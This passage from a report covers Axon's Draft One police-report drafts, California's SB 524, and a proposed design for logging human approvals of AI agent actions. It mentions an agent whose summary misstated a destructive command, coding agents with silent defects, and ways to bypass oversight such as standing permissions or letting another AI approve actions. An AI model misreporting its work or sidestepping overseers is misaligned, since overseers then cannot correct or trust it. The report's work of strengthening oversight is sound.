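A senior product manager at Axon said at a roundtable that the company had decided not to store the drafts because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors. In a criminal case, defence lawyers could ask for a stored draft and compare it with the report. Companies rarely state this motive so openly, and one statement can't show how common it is elsewhere.

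Axon has a reasonable defence for not saving the AI's draft. According to Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, the company says Draft One follows the existing process, in which police keep only the final report and the officer is responsible for all of it. Nobody expects officers to save every version of a report they type themselves. EFF replies that a report typed by an officer has only one author, whereas here a company's software writes the text and an officer changes it. EFF's argument seems stronger, because without both versions nobody can measure the software's errors or check whether officers correct them.

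Without the AI's draft, a dishonest officer whose testimony contradicts the report can claim that the AI wrote the contradictory part, which EFF points out would be hard to disprove. The missing draft also leaves an honest officer unable to prove that the software made a mistake they overlooked. Both officers are responsible for the report because they signed it, so deleting drafts may best protect the people who would otherwise have to answer for the software or for the decision to buy it.

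California changed this with a law passed in October 2025, which took effect the following January. The public defenders' association, whose members would benefit from seeing the drafts, sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's *SB 524* analysis. Under *Penal Code section 13663*, police must disclose the use of AI in the report, and the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it used.

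Under California's law, the draft must be stored but doesn't count as the officer's statement. This removes one good reason to fear keeping it, because a lawyer can't treat the machine's mistake as something the officer once asserted. The draft can still embarrass an officer who left the mistake in. No study described here tests whether officers edit more carefully because of these rules.

Axon responded with a retention feature, which its *Draft One User Guide* announced for December 2025. The feature is off by default so that departments can first update their policies. It saves the original draft but not the edited versions between that draft and the final report. Comparing the draft with the final report will show what the officer changed, but if the two are identical, nobody can tell from this whether the officer checked an accurate draft or didn't read it.

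Departments can turn on other settings meant to make officers read the text. One inserts absurd sentences that the officer has to remove, such as a claim that rock-paper-scissors decided the suspect's fate. An officer could spot these while skimming and still miss a plausible error, such as a "yeah" attributed to the wrong person. Another setting requires officers to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10% and 40%. Deleting or moving words counts as a change, so with a 300-word draft and a 10% threshold, an officer could apparently comply by moving one 30-word sentence. If the draft was already perfectly accurate, the officer would have to make a similarly trivial change or make the draft worse.

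Another form of gaming is easier to detect from the log. Departments can block Draft One for certain incidents, and by default it doesn't work for felonies or arrests. If an officer is blocked and then changes the incident type to get a draft, the audit trail keeps the details of each request, so a supervisor who checks it can see the change.

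## How should an oversight record for AI agents be designed?

An oversight record for AI agents should start automatically, store enough to judge a decision fairly, and go mainly to people who use it to improve the work. Reviewers should sample it at random instead of opening it only after an accident. Companies should plant harmful requests among the real ones to see whether overseers stop them. No study described here has tested this whole design on people who oversee AI agents. Randomised trials in other jobs support some parts, observational studies support others, and several rest on analogy.

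### What the record should contain

The software, rather than the overseer, should start the record. Police used less force at sites where officers couldn't choose when to turn on their body cameras, but the researchers didn't randomly choose those sites, so the evidence is observational, and applying it to overseers is an analogy. Agent software usually starts recording automatically already, but overseers can still avoid individual entries by giving an agent standing permission or letting another AI system approve its actions. The record should treat each such change as a decision and store who made it, what it allows and how many actions later ran under it. Otherwise an engineer could permit 200 commands at once without leaving any of the 200 entries that approving them individually would create.

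Wrongly blocked actions need as full a record as wrongly approved ones. According to the threshold model, an overseer who expects blame mostly for missed harms will block too much, and the Los Angeles police made fewer arrests under a similar imbalance. The police evidence is observational, and no trial has tested whether recording needless blocks corrects the problem. A company could run a sample of blocked commands on a copy of the system to find out what they would have done. It could also log how long the blocks delayed the work. If it can't simulate an action, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, a second person could judge the request.

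The record should also store what the overseer saw. If the agent wrote in its summary that a command would remove unused tables, but the command removed one in use, a reviewer needs both the summary and the command. The record should include the agent's intermediate steps too, since Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by checking only its output.

Experiments with people checking agents' work suggest that the display affects them in ways a log of clicks would miss. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that participants overlooked small but important errors in a long display of the agent's steps. With a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.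 In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a coding agent's work contained a planted defect that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Some participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect but still didn't deal with it successfully. So a log showing that an engineer had the right information on the screen doesn't prove that they understood it. These studies tested displays and checking habits, not records, so they only indirectly support storing the display in the oversight record.

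A reviewer also needs to know how much time the overseer had. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking approvals per hour, the time spent on each request and how long requests have been waiting. Attention faded over a session in Anthropic's test with planted commands, although the researchers didn't randomly vary the workload. Review time should be recorded as context and not used as a target, because overseers can easily game it.

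The table compares two possible entries for the engineer's approval of the clean-up script in the opening case.

| | Poor entry | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approved at 14:02:11 | Approved at 14:02:11, four seconds after the request |
| What the engineer saw | "Run clean-up script" | The full script and the agent's summary, "removes three unused tables" |
| What the screen left out | Not stored | The order system had read one of the tables that morning |
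| Earlier reading | Not stored | Agent's plan open from 13:49 to 13:53 |
| Workload | Not stored | 118th request of the day, 14 waiting, three sessions open |
| Reason, typed beforehand | "OK" | "Plan lists these tables as unused. Last night's backup finished." |
| Agent's permissions | Not stored | Platform manager allowed deletions on live data in March |

A manager who reads the poor entry will probably blame the engineer for not paying attention. The better entry suggests that the engineer had read the plan and that the plan was wrong. The engineer is still partly responsible, having not checked whether anything still used the tables, but the manager can now ask the more useful question of why the plan was wrong.

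### When to ask for reasons and how to give feedback

The software should ask for a written reason only before a few consequential decisions, and a colleague should read the reasons. The randomised trial of antibiotic prescribing supports this. The nonsense reasons that doctors in Riyadh typed to dismiss frequent warnings also support it, though this evidence is observational. Both findings concern doctors, and nobody has established how many reasons a day an overseer can write thoughtfully. Unlike the box in the antibiotic trial, the software should usually ask for a reason whether the overseer approves or blocks an action, so that overseers don't favour one answer to avoid typing.

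The wording of the question may also matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of 36 people who were confident in a coding agent's work but missed its silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific problem. An engineer who has to answer "Why is this safe?" may type that the tests passed. A better question might be "What did you check that would have looked different if this action were harmful?" For the clean-up script, the engineer would have to find out whether anything had read the tables recently. No trial has tested this wording.

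Overseers should learn within minutes if they skip a required check or miss a planted request. The randomised trial on Long Island supports quick feedback, although it gave results to surgical teams rather than to individuals.

Telling overseers about every correct approval could do harm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on searching for targets such as weapons in baggage or tumours in scans. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that there was nothing there, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not consistently worsen. The shift towards answering "nothing there" was larger in studies that gave feedback after every answer, probably because nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The studies differed in other ways too,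 and smaller ones tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high. Even so, an overseer who reads "correct" after each of 199 harmless approvals may approve the next request more readily. It seems safer to tell overseers promptly about missed harms and needless blocks, and leave the rest for a weekly summary.

### Recording managers and limiting who reads the record

The record should also include managers' decisions about workload, deadlines, staffing and permissions. The only trial evidence for this comes from the two police supervisors who wore cameras in Rocinha, and it applies to overseers of AI agents by little more than analogy.

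Managers determine much of what overseers get blamed for, sometimes without realising it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. A manager who picks the first system therefore adds 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, with options such as pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. If a manager lets the queue exceed that limit, the record should link that decision to the approvals overseers made under it.

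Overseers should be able to read their own records at any time. A small review team with no say over pay or dismissal should have routine access, while managers should get results for whole groups. A separate panel could open a named record if there is evidence of recklessness or deliberate harm, which a just culture doesn't protect. The rise in reporting by Danish air traffic controllers supports such limits, but that evidence is a before-and-after comparison from a different job. The company could make the policy credible by publishing how often the panel opened a record and what followed.

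No study described here compares storage periods, so the choice of period is a judgement. Three months would be long enough for the ten-week tests described below. After three months, the company could delete details such as screens and open sessions and keep only a basic log of decisions. For high-risk systems in the European Union, the coming six-month minimum for logs may require a longer period.

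### Why reviewers should sample at random

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to think an event was easier to predict once they know it happened. A manager who knows that the script deleted the wrong table will notice warning signs in the request, and may sincerely believe they would have stopped it. Most decisions in a random sample led to no harm, so reviewers usually have to judge them by what the overseer knew at the time. The sample will also include many of the overseer's good decisions, which nobody looks at after an accident.

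Random review also gives investigators harmless decisions to compare with harmful ones. Suppose that six of ten approvals that led to harm took less than five seconds. If 60% of harmless approvals in a random sample were just as quick, speed doesn't distinguish the two groups. If only 20% were that quick, speed is a warning sign. A company that opens the log only after accidents can't tell which of these is true.

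Reviewers may still know or guess how a decision turned out, so the software should hide the outcome until they have recorded their judgement. After an accident, the company could mix the disputed approval with nine similar ones that caused no harm, and have people who haven't heard about the accident judge all ten. If most of them would also have approved the disputed request, the overseer probably made an ordinary mistake. This is hard to do in a small company where everyone remembers the accident. The argument for random review is statistical, and none of the trials described here compared it with review after harm.

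### What airports learned from fake threats

Random review will rarely catch an overseer missing a harmful action if such actions are rare. A seeded test solves this by planting a case whose correct answer the company already knows. Many airports test baggage screeners this way. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the fake image. In the European Union, screeners who detect too few fake threats have to retrain.

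The tests are there partly because people easily miss rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Recording people doesn't seem to solve this. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mention a study in which filming people as they searched improved their detection overall but didn't reduce the extra misses caused by rarity.

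Becker and colleagues found that seeded tests help. In one experiment, 81 students looked for rare letters among similar ones. They detected 68.7% of the rare letters in an ordinary session and 74.4% in a session that also contained test cases, with no increase in false alarms. But in another experiment, the tests did not help people find a target that never appeared in them. A company that uses only file-deleting commands as tests may therefore make overseers better at noticing deletions but not at noticing a change that slowly corrupts a database.

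Test cases can also make people report a problem more often without making them better at telling real problems from harmless cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared screening by two people with screening by one person who also received many test images. In the experiment with tumour-like shapes, the test images led to more correct detections but also more false alarms. An overseer who responded the same way would block more harmless requests. A company should therefore also plant harmless requests that look suspicious, to see whether overseers block them.

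The best data on whether fake threats measure real skill come from 728 screeners at a European airport. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fake threats over four years, along with tests in which people tried to carry real forbidden items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on fake threats had almost 1.5 times the odds of detecting a real item. But screeners detected only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for fake threats, so a company shouldn't assume that an overseer who stops 90% of planted requests will stop 90% of real ones.

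Some fake threats are easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 images, and 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In a later experiment, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers found that threats were easier to notice when they lined up badly with the rest of the bag. They estimated that removing this flaw would raise the share of missed fake threats only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so imperfect tests can still be useful.

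The evidence comes from controlled laboratory experiments and observational airport results, so the case for using seeded tests with overseers still rests partly on analogy. But Anthropic's study with planted commands at least shows that such tests are practical.

### A worked example

If an overseer handles 200 requests a day, or 1,000 in a five-day week, a 5% random audit covers 10 decisions a day. At six minutes per decision, a reviewer spends an hour a day on the audit. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, the overseer receives about one a week, and the audit includes one about every 20 weeks. Estimating the overseer's catch rate, the share of harmful requests they stop, from the audit alone would take many years.

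The company therefore plants one harmful request for every 100, which gives 10 a week and 100 in ten weeks. The software must not carry out a planted request, even if the overseer approves it. If the overseer stops 80 of the 100, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. After a single week, with only 10 tests, the standard error would be almost 13 points, so managers should ignore one bad week.

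Ten weeks are enough to identify an overseer who misses half the planted requests, but not to rank overseers who perform similarly. If one overseer stops 80 of 100 planted requests and another stops 70, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could explain it.

Buser and colleagues calculated how many tests airports need using reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. The table applies their averages to an overseer who receives 10 tests a week.

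| Reliability | Tests needed at the airport | Time at 10 tests a week | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | About 13 weeks | A first indication, or comparing groups |
| 0.8 | 214 | About 21 weeks | The least for decisions that affect an individual, such as retraining |
| 0.9 | 481 | About 48 weeks | Preferable for such decisions |

An overseer might need more or fewer tests than a screener, because the reliability of test scores depends on how much people differ in skill. As screeners improved and most scored near the top, the airport needed about twice as many tests to tell them apart. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

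The company also needs to count needless blocks. If the overseer blocks 30 requests a week, the 5% audit will include only one or two of them, so reviewers should examine another 10 randomly chosen blocks. The company could plant 10 harmless but odd-looking requests a week. An overseer who stops 95 of 100 harmful requests but blocks 60 of 100 harmless ones may be blocking anything unfamiliar.

### Objections to this design

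A court can demand a learning-oriented record, whatever the company promised. The company can limit what it would have to hand over by deleting details on a fixed schedule, though it generally can't keep deleting records once it expects a lawsuit. It should tell overseers plainly that a court could obtain the rest. It can also argue that a court could demand a thin log just as easily, and that the thin log might make the overseer look worse. A law like Denmark's would offer better protection, but it doesn't cover accidents, which overseers probably worry about most.

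Protecting overseers from blame can also hide recklessness. Seeded tests, which plant test requests among the real ones, partly address this because they can identify careless overseers without relying on anyone to report them. If someone still misses many planted requests after retraining, the company can give them different work without deciding whether they deserve blame. This approach works less well for a single reckless act, which random review will probably miss. The overseer may also see the new job as a punishment.

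Some overseers will object, with some justification, that such a detailed record is surveillance. The better entry in the table shows a manager when the engineer read the plan and how many sessions were open, and a company could use the same data to rank engineers by speed. The company should record what someone did about a particular request, but not their face, keystrokes or eye movements. It should also stop collecting anything that reviewers don't use. Overseers have reason to doubt that a company would keep to these limits, because trucking companies added other monitoring to their logging devices. Letting a union control access to names, as happens at some airlines, would reassure overseers more than a company's promise. Many engineers have no union, and there is no fully satisfactory answer to their objection.

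Overseers may also learn to recognise the tests. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit agency, describes undercover tests in which people tried to carry forbidden items through airport checkpoints. When a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, officials found that screeners did worse than in the tests local staff had run. Officials suspected that local staff had struggled to keep the tests secret, partly because it was hard to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after headquarters began to discuss the contractor's findings more often with local staff.

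An overseer who blocks a dangerous request because they suspect a test does no harm, since blocking is right either way. Tests are a problem when they have telltale features that real dangerous requests lack. Companies can have outsiders write the tests, base some on real near misses and keep replacing them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests having people judge past requests with plenty of time, then comparing their answers with what overseers caught under a normal workload. These measures are a fairly good solution if somebody maintains the programme, but GAO found that nearly 14% of American airports submitted no fake-threat results in 2013.

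### A trial of blame-oriented and learning-oriented records

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on overseers for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks or theory. A randomised trial in a workplace could test this design's main assumption, that overseers do better when the company uses the record only for learning.

The trial could randomly assign forty teams of five overseers, half to each kind of record. It should assign whole teams because colleagues influence each other, which may have hidden part of the effect in the police camera trials. All the teams would use the same agents and log, and receive the same planted requests and equally fast feedback, so that only the use of the record would differ. In the blame-oriented group, managers would see each overseer's results and could use them for appraisals and discipline. In the learning-oriented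 group, only the overseer and the review team would see them, except in cases of suspected recklessness.

| Behaviour | Main outcome | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Share of planted harmful requests that overseers stop | Mistakes that overseers report themselves |
| Defensive behaviour | Share of planted harmless requests that overseers block | Needless blocks of real requests, and requests they pass to someone else |
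| Gaming | Share of written reasons that the log contradicts, such as a claim to have read a file the overseer never opened | Review times just above a required minimum, and new standing permissions |

With 100 planted harmful requests for each overseer, this trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points in the catch rate. This estimate holds if overseers' true catch rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and differences between teams account for a tenth of the variation. A third group with only a basic log would help separate the effect of detailed recording from that of blame.

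The researchers should ask overseers at the start and end of the trial how they expect the company to use the record. If both groups expect punishment, the trial hasn't compared the two kinds of recording. The trial should last longer than ten weeks, preferably a year, because staff may not believe a promise of protection until they have seen what happens after a serious mistake. For ethical reasons, the blame-oriented group shouldn't face harsher rules than the company already has.

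If the blame-oriented teams stopped more harmful requests without blocking more harmless ones or writing more false reasons, the case for limiting discipline would be much weaker. If they stopped more harmful and more harmless requests, the company would have to compare the costs. The earlier example put the cost of a missed harm at 100 and a needless block at 5. If each overseer sees one real harmful request a week, a catch rate 5 percentage points higher saves 5 a week per overseer. If needless blocks also rose from 1% to 2% of the other 999 requests, the extra blocks would cost about 50 a week.
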